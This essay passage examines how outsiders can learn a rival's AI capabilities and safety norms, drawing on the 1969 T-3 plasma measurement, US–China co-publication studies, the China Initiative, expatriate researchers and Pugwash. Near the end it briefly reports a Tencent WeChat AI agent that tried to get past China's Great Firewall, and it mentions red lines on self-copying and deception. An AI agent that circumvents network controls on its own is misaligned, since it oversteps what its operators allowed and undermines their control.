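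Mel Gottlieb, who ran the Princeton laboratory, told Artsimovich that this was impossible. He thought the Soviet team must have measured runaway electrons, a small number of very fast particles that can make a plasma look much hotter than it is. The team had measured the temperature indirectly, so it could not easily prove him wrong.

Physicists at Culham, the British fusion laboratory, had a better way to measure plasma temperature. Their method, Thomson scattering, sends a laser beam through the plasma. The electrons scatter a little of the light, and their motion changes its wavelength. Hotter electrons spread the light over a wider range of wavelengths, and the width of the spread grows with the square root of the temperature. The method also answered Gottlieb's objection, because a few runaway electrons could not produce the smooth, bell-shaped spread that comes from the bulk of a hot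 plasma.

Connor and Windsor (2011), in *Derek Robinson*, a memoir of one of the British physicists, date Artsimovich's invitation to 1967. At the Novosibirsk conference the two sides agreed to follow it up. Robinson moved to Moscow for 13 months in October 1968, about six weeks after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. He went under an existing exchange agreement between Culham and the Kurchatov Institute, which ran T-3, and needed permission to go more than 50 kilometres from the city. His colleagues joined him in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of equipment, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*.

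Their first attempt failed. The laser worked while T-3 was empty, but light from impurities in the plasma drowned out the signal. The team switched to a back-up mode, which delivered a tenth of the energy in a pulse of 20 to 30 billionths of a second. The detectors then collected light for only about a hundred-thousandth as long, so they picked up far less stray light, and the signal rose to about ten times the noise. But the more intense beam made bubbles in a quartz prism, and the bubbles blocked the beam. Robinson and his Soviet colleagues saw the signal in early July, while the other British physicists were at home.

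By 6 August they had 88 results. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (Peacock, Robinson, Forrest and colleagues, 1969) reported temperatures of 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or about 1 to 12 million degrees, and densities of 1 to 3 × 10¹³ electrons per cubic centimetre. The results agreed with those from other methods wherever the team could compare them directly. Connor and Windsor add that the densities were 50 percent higher than the Soviet microwave technique had suggested, so the visitors corrected some of their hosts' measurements as well as supporting their claims.

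Princeton decided at once to rebuild its machine as a tokamak, and ITER reports that the rebuilt machine matched T-3 six months later. Laboratories in France, Japan and Germany also turned to tokamaks. The Soviet Union had already published the basic design, and Western laboratories had lacked only a reason to believe that it worked.

The Soviet side gained too. Volodya Sannikov, a Soviet physicist, worked on the measurements and co-wrote the paper, so his institute learned how to use a laser thermometer. Soviet scientists also got credit for a result that many foreigners had dismissed. A rival has good reason to open its laboratory when outsiders doubt results it knows to be true.

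### An equivalent for AI

Outsiders can test open-weight models on their own, but they would need a partner to check claims about an unreleased model, the cost of a training run or the performance of a new chip. The nearest equivalent to the T-3 measurement would be an evaluation in which the visitors bring the tests, the hosts supply the model or machine, and both publish the results. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) make a related recommendation for open benchmarks and evaluations that work across borders, partly so that third countries can keep working with both the United States and China.

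Testing a lab's AI model is harder for visitors than measuring a plasma. The Soviet physicists could learn exactly how the laser worked without making T-3 any hotter, but a lab that sees private test questions can train its next model on them, which ruins the test. The visitors could keep the questions secret by running the model on their own computers, but the lab would have to give them its weights.

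The visitors also need to know what they are testing. T-3 was a single machine that the British could open up and fit with windows, whereas a lab could quietly substitute a model prepared for the occasion. AI capability also has no agreed unit, as temperature does, which is partly why DeepSeek and CAISI, using different tests, reached such different estimates of V4 Pro's lag.

A joint evaluation can also transfer technology. If the partners investigate why a model keeps failing at some task, the developer gets advice on how to improve it. Speed also matters, since Culham took about eight months to go from assembling a team to having results, longer than the average seven-month lag of Chinese models behind American ones.

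A chip test might be easier than a model test. Cunningham disputed the leaked DeepSeek transcript's figure for how many Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip in training. Engineers could settle this by training the same mid-sized model on both and timing the runs. Huawei would have much the same motive to allow the test as Artsimovich had, since foreigners doubt its product. But if the visiting engineers had to fix Huawei's software to get the test running, they would be giving Huawei the help it most needs. American restrictions on Huawei would also keep many American engineers away, so the testers might have to come from another country, as they did in 1969.

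### What remains of US–China collaboration

American and Chinese researchers co-wrote 64,325 AI publications between 2010 and 2021, according to one database cited by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, in *AI entanglements*. The next most productive pair of countries, Britain and the United States, produced little more than a third as many.

The partnership has since weakened. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years, told The Wire China that the share of papers with both Chinese and American authors has been falling and that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) also dates the fall in US–China collaboration to 2019, before the pandemic, so Covid may have deepened the decline but cannot have started it. The paper finds a smaller drop in collaboration between China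 and the European Union.

Gallo and colleagues looked further back. They collected almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and counted how often each pair of countries wrote together. Raw counts favour large countries, so they estimated how many joint papers each pair would produce if countries chose partners at random while keeping roughly the same totals. The score for a pair is

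z = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) ÷ standard deviation

Gallo and colleagues treated a tie between two countries as significant when its z-score was above 2. In 2017–2021 the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other. The number of joint US–China papers had grown since 2000 but fell further and further short of what the two countries' output would predict. The same was true of citations between them. Such scores can change simply because the counts grow, but the gap looked even wider after the researchers adjusted for the variance in their method. The gap was widening well before 2018, so recent political conflict can explain only part of it.

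The AI papers in their data stop in 2021, a year before Washington's broad controls on chip exports. The evidence for 2026 is mostly testimony. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that people worry about whether even to give a talk at a Chinese university. The two governments renewed their science agreement in narrower form in December 2024, but that does little to help professors who fear attention.

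Each side can still learn from work it reads. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to identify AI patents and found about 650,000 in each country between 2010 and 2023. They then measured how strongly inventors in one country drew on the other. For Chinese patents, their index is the number of citations per available US patent divided by the number of citations per available Chinese patent. An index of 1 means no preference, and a lower one means Chinese inventors favour domestic work. If they cite 100 US patents and 100 Chinese ones but have twice as many US patents to choose from, the index is 0.5.

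The index has risen in both directions since about 2005. But Chinese AI patents cite American work more than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese work less than other American patents do. The imbalance is largest in algorithms and data-intensive fields and smaller in hardware. American inventors may have overlooked useful Chinese work, or there may have been less of it to cite before 2023. Patents are an imperfect record of learning, because examiners add some of the citations and many AI labs publish their methods without patenting them.

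These results can be consistent with Gallo and colleagues' finding on citations because the two studies use different baselines. Citations between the countries can grow faster than domestic citations and still be fewer than two such large producers of research would exchange if nationality made no difference.

Papers and patents show little about the companies that make China's best models. An American who writes papers with a Tsinghua professor learns mainly about Tsinghua. But Chinese professors lend students to these companies, so the American may also hear which companies the students join and what the students think of them. As joint projects end, fewer Americans have a Chinese colleague to ask.

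### European collaboration to 2022

Collaboration between Europe and China was still growing when MERICS studied it in 2023. MERICS counted 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with authors in both places. More than twice as many appeared in 2021 as in 2017, and their share of Europe's AI papers doubled to about 10 percent.

British institutions took part in 47 percent of the joint papers, and German ones in about 12 percent. In 2021, 21 percent of all British AI papers had a Chinese co-author, while about 3 percent of China's English-language AI papers had a British one. MERICS thought Britain might depend on Chinese talent, but Gallo and colleagues found Britain and Germany moving closer to the United States and away from China. Both views can be right, because Britain's papers with China could multiply and still grow more slowly than the two countries' total output would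 predict. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel were moving closer to both the United States and China, which makes them plausible hosts for a joint evaluation.

About 44 percent of the papers in the MERICS collection had a co-author at a Chinese institution that the military controlled or had close ties with. That figure is a poor guide to how much of the research was dangerous, because many of the papers with such universities dealt with medicine or the environment, and MERICS left out Tsinghua, which does important military research. A project's subject matters at least as much as the partner institution. In 2022, for example, a researcher at the German military's university in Munich co-wrote a paper with a Chinese military university on extracting data from satellite and aerial images, which is a step towards automated targeting.

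MERICS also found that individual researchers, not agreements between institutions, drove most of the collaboration. Many authors with European addresses were probably Chinese students or postdocs. A European university could therefore have hundreds of joint papers but few staff who had ever worked in a Chinese lab.

### The China Initiative and its effects

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage. It argued that around 60 percent of trade-secret theft cases had some connection to China, a figure that *Changes in co-publication patterns* quotes. Yaqiu Wang, a critic of how officials have treated Chinese scientists, accepts in ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025) that the espionage threat is real and that the government had good reason for some of its restrictions.

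The 60 percent figure is about theft cases, not scientists, so it could be accurate even if almost everyone who worked with Chinese colleagues was honest. It also offers little support for concentrating on universities, since most trade secrets belong to companies. Yet Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *Caught in the Crossfire* that the programme mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin over matters such as failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions on grant applications. Funding agencies need to know who else pays a researcher, but a missing disclosure does not show that any technology changed hands. By the paper's count, the programme openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged two dozen.

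The best-known scientist charged under the China Initiative was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. The government arrested him in January 2021 and dropped all charges a year later. By then his lab had closed and his research group had dispersed. The Justice Department stopped using the name "China Initiative" in early 2022, though Xie and colleagues thought the programme continued in substance.

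*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 US scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. Before 2019 the two groups looked alike. Afterwards, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the comparison group. Their funding from all sources fell by 10.8 percent, though this result is less certain.

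Some stopped publishing. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still active, compared with 95 percent of the others. Most of those who left were of Asian descent, and departures were concentrated in fields such as engineering, computing and physics.

The matching makes these results fairly persuasive, but it can't separate the effect of the China Initiative from other changes after 2018 that affected people who worked with China. Universities tightened their own rules, and China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries during the pandemic. Lower funding also doesn't prove that agencies rejected more applications, because some scientists stopped applying.

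Xie and colleagues found evidence of this in a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities, carried out between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of them feared legal trouble over mistakes on the forms, and two-thirds worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. Across the whole sample, 65 percent worried about collaborating with China.

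The survey probably overstates the fear, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. They had no complete list of such researchers to sample from, and people with a grievance were more likely to answer. They also ran it for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which scientists had founded in response to Chen's arrest. Even if the true proportion worried about collaboration were half as high, it would be about a third.

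Some scientists protected their funding by changing subject. Li and colleagues compared the journals cited in each scientist's new and earlier papers, and found that people with Chinese co-authors moved further from their old topics after 2019. On average, this reduced their funding losses. It did not help early-career scientists or those of Asian descent, and in high-risk fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, people who switched lost even more. Chen moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. Washington has good reason to want experts who can judge Chinese work on semiconductors, but the pressure on collaborators encouraged such people to study something else.

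## Expatriate and returning researchers

Expatriate researchers, who work outside the country where they were born or trained, and returnees, who go home after studying or working abroad, know two research systems firsthand. An American professor who has stopped writing papers with researchers in China may still have a colleague who trained there. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) lists "strategic visibility" among the benefits to the United States of attracting foreign talent.

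### What they know, and for how long

Someone who has worked in a Chinese lab can explain things that visitors misread. Zhang Chi's description of naps at ByteDance, for example, gave a milder explanation for the cots that Xu had taken as a sign of hardship.

Former insiders also know whose work to read. Chinese institutions publish too many papers for an outsider to follow, but a former classmate may know which professor checks results carefully and which group rushes. If a lab says it trained a model entirely on Chinese chips, former insiders will also ask whether it was a large language model or, as in Z.ai's case, a much smaller image model.

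This knowledge goes out of date. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua, took his doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). While there, he and his co-authors wrote the paper on ResNet, a neural-network design whose central idea most generative AI models now use. He left the lab in 2016, seven years before DeepSeek and Moonshot existed, and is now a professor at MIT who also works for Google DeepMind. He can describe at first hand how a very good Beijing lab worked then, but he would have to rely on friends and former students for information about the labs of 2026.

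Some kinds of knowledge last longer than others. The times below are rough estimates.

| Question for someone who has left | How long the answer stays useful | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does the lab have? | Months | Confidentiality |
| What is it working on? | Months | Confidentiality |
| Who decides which experiments get chips? | A year or two, or until a reorganisation | Partly confidential |
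| Whose results hold up? | Several years | Friendships and grudges |
| How do students get into the labs? | Several years | Few |
| What does a phrase in an official document usually mean? | A decade or more | Few |

A returning researcher is a source of insight for both countries. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote widely cited papers there with some of the world's most influential AI researchers, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). Those co-authors have a good idea of how he chooses problems. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. He knows how an American lab worked very recently, though his knowledge will become outdated,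 as will that of Yang's co-authors.

### Do ideas travel with people?

The collapse of the Soviet Union gave economists a way to test whether scientists who emigrate spread knowledge of their earlier work. Before 1991, Soviet scientists could rarely travel to the West, and few Americans could read their work. Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers then moved to the United States within a decade. In *Immigration and Ideas*, Ganguli (2015) asked whether Americans cited a scientist's Soviet-era papers more often after the scientist arrived.

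An earlier version of the study, Ganguli's *Immigration & Ideas* (2012), identified scientists who had published in leading Soviet journals around the time of the collapse, and took the first year each published from an American address as the year of the move. It then counted American citations of the papers they had written between 1980 and 1990, excluding self-citations and citing papers with a Russian co-author.

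A simple comparison would have misled her, because the emigrants were already better known. On average, the authors of emigrants' papers had more than twice as many citations as the authors of papers by people who did not move to the United States. She therefore matched each emigrant's paper with a similar one by a scientist who had not moved there. The two papers had to be alike in year, number of co-authors and earlier American citations, and their authors alike in field, career stage, total citations and foreign contacts. This produced 1,224 pairs, for which she estimated

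citations of emigrant's paper − citations of matched paper = β₀ + β₁ × move + age effect + pair effect

Here "move" is 0 before the emigrant arrives and 1 afterwards, so β₁ measures how the gap between the two papers changes. If both papers lose readers as they age but the emigrant's paper loses fewer, β₁ is positive.

Ganguli found that after Soviet scientists emigrated to the United States, their earlier papers each gained about 0.03 extra American citations a year, or about one for every 33 papers. The gap opened about two years after the move and faded a few years later. The effect is small, although the papers had started with only about 1.3 American citations each. Ganguli also compared cities and found that citations of Soviet work in a city and field grew about 20 percentage points faster for each additional emigrant there. This is weaker evidence, since emigrants may have chosen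 cities where people were already interested in their work.

The same problem could affect the matched pairs. If American interest in a scientist was rising for some other reason, it could have produced both the job offer and the citations. The matching also discarded just over half of the emigrants' papers, including many by the most famous scientists, who had no close equivalent among those who stayed. Some citations may also have been only a courtesy to a new colleague.

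The effect was strongest in the life sciences and chemistry, weak in physics and absent in mathematics. Ganguli suggests that physics institutes were among the first in Russia to get internet access, so their ideas reached Americans without emigrants. Emigrants may therefore matter less in AI, where papers are online and mostly in English. But the 2015 article also found that emigration helped most with influential papers and those that Americans could already get. In a summary for policymakers, *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?* (2014), Ganguli takes this as a sign that meeting the authors passes on tacit knowledge. A simpler explanation would be that emigrants told their new colleagues which papers were worth reading. Chinese AI research is easy to get but hard to sort through, so an expatriate's advice on what to read is probably still valuable.

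Knowing about someone's ideas does not always lead to better work. Borjas and Doran, in *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, found little evidence that the arrival of Soviet scientists made scientists already in the United States more productive. But for anyone trying to understand a rival, most of the benefit comes from knowing about the ideas, even if their own work does not improve.

Evidence about AI staff is less direct. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to map how people in AI jobs moved between companies from 2010 to 2022. It scored each company's position in the network by how many people moved there and from which firms. Allowing for workforce size and assets, a company whose score was one standard deviation higher was worth about 2.3 percent more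 the following year. This could be because staff carry useful know-how between employers, or because good engineers join companies they expect to do well. The study did not trace any ideas, and it counted only moves between companies with headquarters in the same region, so it can't show the effect of moves between Beijing and California.

### Three counts of who has moved

Sheehan and Zhuang started from a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019 and classed them as Chinese if their first degree was from China. In 2019, 100 of the Chinese researchers were at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still in the United States, 10 had gone to China and 3 were elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true share who went to China could be between about 5 and 18 percent. The ten who went included two founders of start-ups, two senior figures at technology companies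 and five professors at leading universities.

The study follows people who were already publishing at a top conference seven years ago, and younger researchers may choose differently. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around them were going back to China, though that is one person's impression. In other fields the movement looks larger. According to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), thousands of Chinese researchers are leaving the US.

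The second count caused some confusion in the press. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. The Straits Times also ran the article, as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) said that one researcher had "made the reverse move from the United States to China". A reader could easily conclude that hardly any Chinese researchers return home.

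The figure comes from Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, for which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied more than 10,000 authors of NeurIPS 2025 papers. They compared people with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States with people with American first degrees who work in China. The ratio excludes people like Yang Zhilin, who has a Chinese first degree and works in China. A student from Shanghai who went to college in California and then returned home would count among those with American first degrees. The ratio shows how few people in that group work in Chinese AI research, and the published percentages imply that the sample included at most about 60 of them.

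In the same data, 69 percent of researchers with Chinese first degrees were working in China, up from 57 percent in 2022. Yet among researchers working in the United States, the share with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points. Both shares could rise because Chinese universities now produce many more of the conference's authors. The data may not yet reflect recent American visa limits, since many of these researchers moved years ago.

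The third count covers DeepSeek's staff. For the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Zegart and Johnston (2025) wrote *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They used OpenAlex, an online catalogue of research, to look up the researchers named on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 whose employers or universities were known, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions and 49 had been at an American one, 31 of them for a single year. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update covered seven papers and had similar results.

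OpenAlex builds its profiles automatically and seems to have merged people who share a name. The study lists Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but he studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in China. Other DeepSeek authors appear with past or current posts at Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas. Mistakes like these add foreign posts that people never held, so the share trained entirely in China is probably higher than 55 percent. They also inflate citation counts, which weakens the finding that the authors with American experience were the most accomplished.

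| Source | People counted | How it decides who has moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 NeurIPS 2019 authors in the US | First degree in China, workplace in 2019 and 2025 | 87 in the US, 10 in China, 3 elsewhere |
| Carnegie Endowment | More than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors | Country of first degree against country of work | 30 Chinese-trained in the US for each American-trained in China |
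| Zegart and Johnston | 201 authors of five DeepSeek papers | Every institution listed in OpenAlex | 111 only ever in China, 49 with US ties |
| Hoover Institution | 271 authors of seven DeepSeek papers | Every institution listed in OpenAlex | 145 only ever in China, 80 with US ties |

Zegart and Johnston conclude from a list of DeepSeek authors that American universities train people who then leave. This seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang, who started with a group of Chinese researchers in the United States and followed it over time. Estimating how many leave requires following such a group, because a list of DeepSeek authors contains almost nobody who stayed in America.

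### What outsiders lose when a workforce trains at home

Most of DeepSeek's researchers have no former American supervisor or lab-mate. Even in OpenAlex's data, which overstates American ties, only 8 of the 28 core team members whose careers are known had any. The 49 authors with such ties had been at 65 American institutions, with no more than three at any one of them. An American hoping to learn about DeepSeek from its researchers' former colleagues would have to ask at dozens of places, mostly about people who had stayed for a year.

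Expatriates in the United States have former university classmates in China, some of whom now run teams. These friendships don't extend to the doctoral students who do much of the labs' research, because someone who graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, for example, left before most of those students started university.

Relying on expatriates therefore gives a lopsided picture. Someone in Pittsburgh can easily find people who know Moonshot's founder but may not know anyone who has worked with DeepSeek's. An analyst who generalises from labs led by returnees will probably overestimate how much Chinese researchers think like American ones.

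In CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects famous researchers and founders to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers move less. Li calls what would stop moving "the tacit layer". This would be a serious loss for outsiders, because mid-career engineers know how a lab runs from day to day, while founders have more reason to promote their companies.

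Outsiders can make up some of the loss by sending researchers to China. Beijing has introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offers them large research grants. An American who accepted a grant would learn things that a Chinese expatriate in California could not, but would also take know-how to China. Outsiders can also meet Chinese researchers in Singapore, which has two universities that the Carnegie Endowment now ranks among the world's top 20 institutions for AI talent.

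### Qian Xuesen and the restriction that backfired

People who warn against driving Chinese scientists out of the United States often cite Qian Xuesen. He arrived as a graduate student in 1935, worked on rockets at Caltech and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The American military sent him to Germany in 1945 to question German rocket engineers. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

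The following year the government withdrew Qian's security clearance, alleging that he had been a Communist in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. They then ruled that he should be deported but kept him in the country for five more years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in September 1955, after American and Chinese diplomats negotiated in Geneva. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official when Qian lost his clearance, later called his treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done. In 1956 Qian took charge of China's new missile research institute, and by 1966 China had fired a missile with a nuclear warhead.

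The five-year delay may well have made Qian's military secrets obsolete, but he still knew how to organise a rocket programme and train engineers, which was the knowledge China needed most. A government that relies on delay today would have the same problem. After a year, most details of a training run are worthless, but a researcher's judgement about which experiments to run stays useful for much longer.

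Qian's case also supports the claim that suspicion can drive away someone who meant to stay, since he had applied for citizenship the year before. It doesn't show that suspicion usually has this effect. Most of the Chinese AI researchers Sheehan and Zhuang traced stayed through the China Initiative, the pandemic and several rounds of visa restrictions. Scientists who stayed despite being under suspicion get less attention than Qian, who is remembered for what he did afterwards.

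A single departure probably also helps China less now than it did in 1955. China had few rocket specialists then, although the Soviet Union supplied a missile to copy and engineers to help. Now it has thousands of AI researchers, and DeepSeek's founder built his lab without American training. One returnee can still build a leading lab, as Yang did, but there is no evidence that suspicion drove him home.

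The United States could lose more than it did in Qian's time, because so many of its researchers come from China. Seven of the 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were born there (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know how many Chinese researchers spy, but that any losses to spying could hardly match what Chinese researchers contribute, which he put at a quarter to a third of American AI research. This is a strong argument against excluding Chinese researchers as a group, but it does not help an official decide whether a particular person should work on a sensitive project.

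Withdrawing someone's access to classified work can be reasonable, but it was what first made Qian want to leave. Officials who do this can at least avoid taking further measures against the person. The government could have let Qian keep teaching at Caltech without subjecting him to searches, detention and five years of supervision.

### What the researchers risk

Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt racially profiled by the US government. Engineers also told Sheehan and Zhuang that American customs officers had taken and searched their phones and laptops, or those of people they knew. Asking expatriates for information about China adds to this pressure, particularly when a government does the asking. If American agencies treat Chinese researchers as sources, Beijing has a reason to treat them as spies, and those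 who never spoke to an agency will come under suspicion too.

An expatriate with parents in China also has to consider the risk to them. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that Chinese officials had harassed the families of some students who took part in political activity abroad. There is little public evidence of similar pressure over technical conversations about AI, but a researcher can't be sure what officials will tolerate, and the parents would suffer if the researcher guessed wrong. Beijing also requires some AI specialists to get approval before travelling abroad, which gives visiting relatives and colleagues another reason for caution.

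Researchers also owe former employers, such as ByteDance or Google, confidentiality about unpublished methods, chip numbers and plans. An interviewer who asks about these invites a breach of contract and perhaps a lawsuit. The request can also turn a search for insight into technology transfer.

Interviewers do better to ask expatriates for help interpreting public material. An expatriate can explain a job advertisement, recommend a careful research group or translate an official phrase without betraying anyone. Interviewers should explain who will see the answers and accept a refusal without asking why. They should also look for people by what they have worked on, not by surname, since a Chinese-American engineer from Ohio may know no more about Beijing's labs than any other engineer from Ohio.

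## Learning a rival's norms on AI safety

An expatriate can explain what a Chinese official means by "safety", but probably can't predict what a lab would do if its new model failed a safety test a week before launch. That depends on the lab's norms, which are harder to learn than its capabilities. CAISI measured the capabilities of DeepSeek's V4 Pro without the company's help, but no outsider can test whether DeepSeek would postpone a release, because a lab shows how much it cares about safety only when safety conflicts with its other goals.

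Until then, outsiders have to rely on what people say and write. An official statement may describe what a company does every day, what it hopes to do or what its government wants to hear. Competition can also lead companies to depart from their policies. The British writer who described the 2026 tour for Lingua Sinica tested an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, which Tencent had added to its WeChat app. The agent tried to get past the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Tencent almost certainly didn't want that, and the writer blames the pressure on companies to release agents quickly.

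Translation adds to the difficulty. *Anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, also means security. In China it has more often referred to public order and social stability than to machines escaping human control, as Paul Triolo explains in the Asia Society's report from Shanghai. An American and a Chinese official can agree that AI must be safe while having different dangers in mind.

### Senior scientists in track-two talks

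In a track-two dialogue, experts from rival countries talk without formally representing their governments. The best known on AI safety are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brought Chinese and Western scientists together in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai between October 2023 and July 2025. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people design weapons of mass destruction.

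These statements show that some of China's most eminent scientists share their Western colleagues' worries, but they are much weaker evidence of what companies think. The Lingua Sinica writer came home doubting that university scientists such as Yao and Gao Wen spoke for the businesses building the models. Some technicians at Moonshot dismissed the kind of research Yao wants more of, even though the company has ties to Tsinghua, where he teaches.

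Yao may know more about Beijing's thinking. Xi Jinping wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work, and a scientist with that standing can take ideas from a foreign meeting to people in power.

### What Pugwash achieved

Scientists tried something similar during the Cold War. In July 1957, 22 researchers from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The meetings continued elsewhere under the Pugwash name.

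One proposal by American and Soviet scientists can be traced into official policy. In nuclear test ban negotiations, Washington wanted inspectors to visit Soviet sites where instruments had detected a suspicious tremor, but Moscow regarded inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, scientists from both countries jointly proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", which would need no foreign staff. On 19 December, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy and offered to put three such stations on Soviet territory and accept two or three inspections a year.

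The idea had reached the top of the Soviet government in three months, but it did not produce an agreement. The test-ban treaty of August 1963 left out underground tests, so it needed neither boxes nor inspectors. Khrushchev had also misjudged how many inspections Kennedy would accept. Kennedy's side wanted eight to ten, but Khrushchev's letter cited a lower figure and attributed it to a private conversation with Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, who denied having given it. Anyone who takes a frank remark by a rival's expert for the rival's policy can make the same mistake.

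Pugwash may have been more useful for learning what the other side believed. At a meeting in Udaipur, India, in 1964, the American engineer Jack Ruina and the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would lead both countries to build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues were mostly unpersuaded, because they saw nothing wrong with a weapon that only defends. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, gave President Johnson much the same answer in 1967, so the scientists had in effect previewed their government's position.

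In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences, and some participants thought years of such conversations had changed Soviet minds. That is plausible, but Moscow had other reasons to sign. Its own system was expensive and of doubtful use, and Congress had funded an American one.

### Chinese frameworks and safety institutes

Chinese companies have made written promises about safety. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 15 other companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would not release a model. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of domestic commitments, one of which was to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Signing shows that a company publicly accepts a norm, but not who inside the company could stop a launch.

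In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, went into more detail. They published a framework with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which a model must not cross. It covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. But the companies that make China's leading models are not obliged to use it.

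At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Triolo found that China's safety institutions had grown a great deal in a year. He now thinks foreign observers were asking the wrong question when they asked why China had no equivalent of the UK's AI Security Institute, because Beijing has spread the work across a network. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in 2025, links some of the organisations involved.

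He describes a division of labour between Shanghai and Beijing. The Shanghai laboratory builds testing tools, including OpenCompass, which runs models through hundreds of benchmarks. The laboratory also trains large models, so its staff understand the engineering that a good evaluation requires. In Beijing, an institute at Tsinghua works on international standards, while the researcher Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance studies catastrophic and existential risks.

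Triolo gives good evidence of growth but also reports its limits. The Shanghai laboratory develops models, does commercial work and might one day judge its competitors. There is little public evidence that it can legally demand access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's unreleased models, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them. It may also lack credibility with the people it would judge. One Chinese researcher, speaking to the 2026 visitors, called domestic benchmarks unreliable and reported relying on Western evaluators to judge new models instead.

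### What working researchers told visitors

The researchers the 2026 visitors met mostly accepted that AI should be safe, but many did not see this as their job. According to Kevin Xu in Interconnected, they believed their government should and could make sure AI was safe. Xu thinks the political system explains this attitude. An American researcher who worries about AI can go on podcasts or lobby lawmakers, but a junior researcher in Beijing has no comparable outlet, and so has little reason to spend time on the question.

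Moonshot's technicians called safety research "overrated" and said there was little need to study superintelligence. One worried more about AI's effect on jobs than about human extinction, and said AGI would arrive when AI could do his job as well as he could.

Several researchers at different labs gave Xu's group nearly the same definition: "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" They seemed excited by this and expected to move on to something else if it happened. Another Moonshot researcher joked that AGI was the friends you make along the way, and a screen in Z.ai's showroom permanently showed the company's progress towards AGI as 42 percent, a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The repeated definition may be a joke that had spread between the labs, but its popularity at several companies is still some evidence of a shared attitude.

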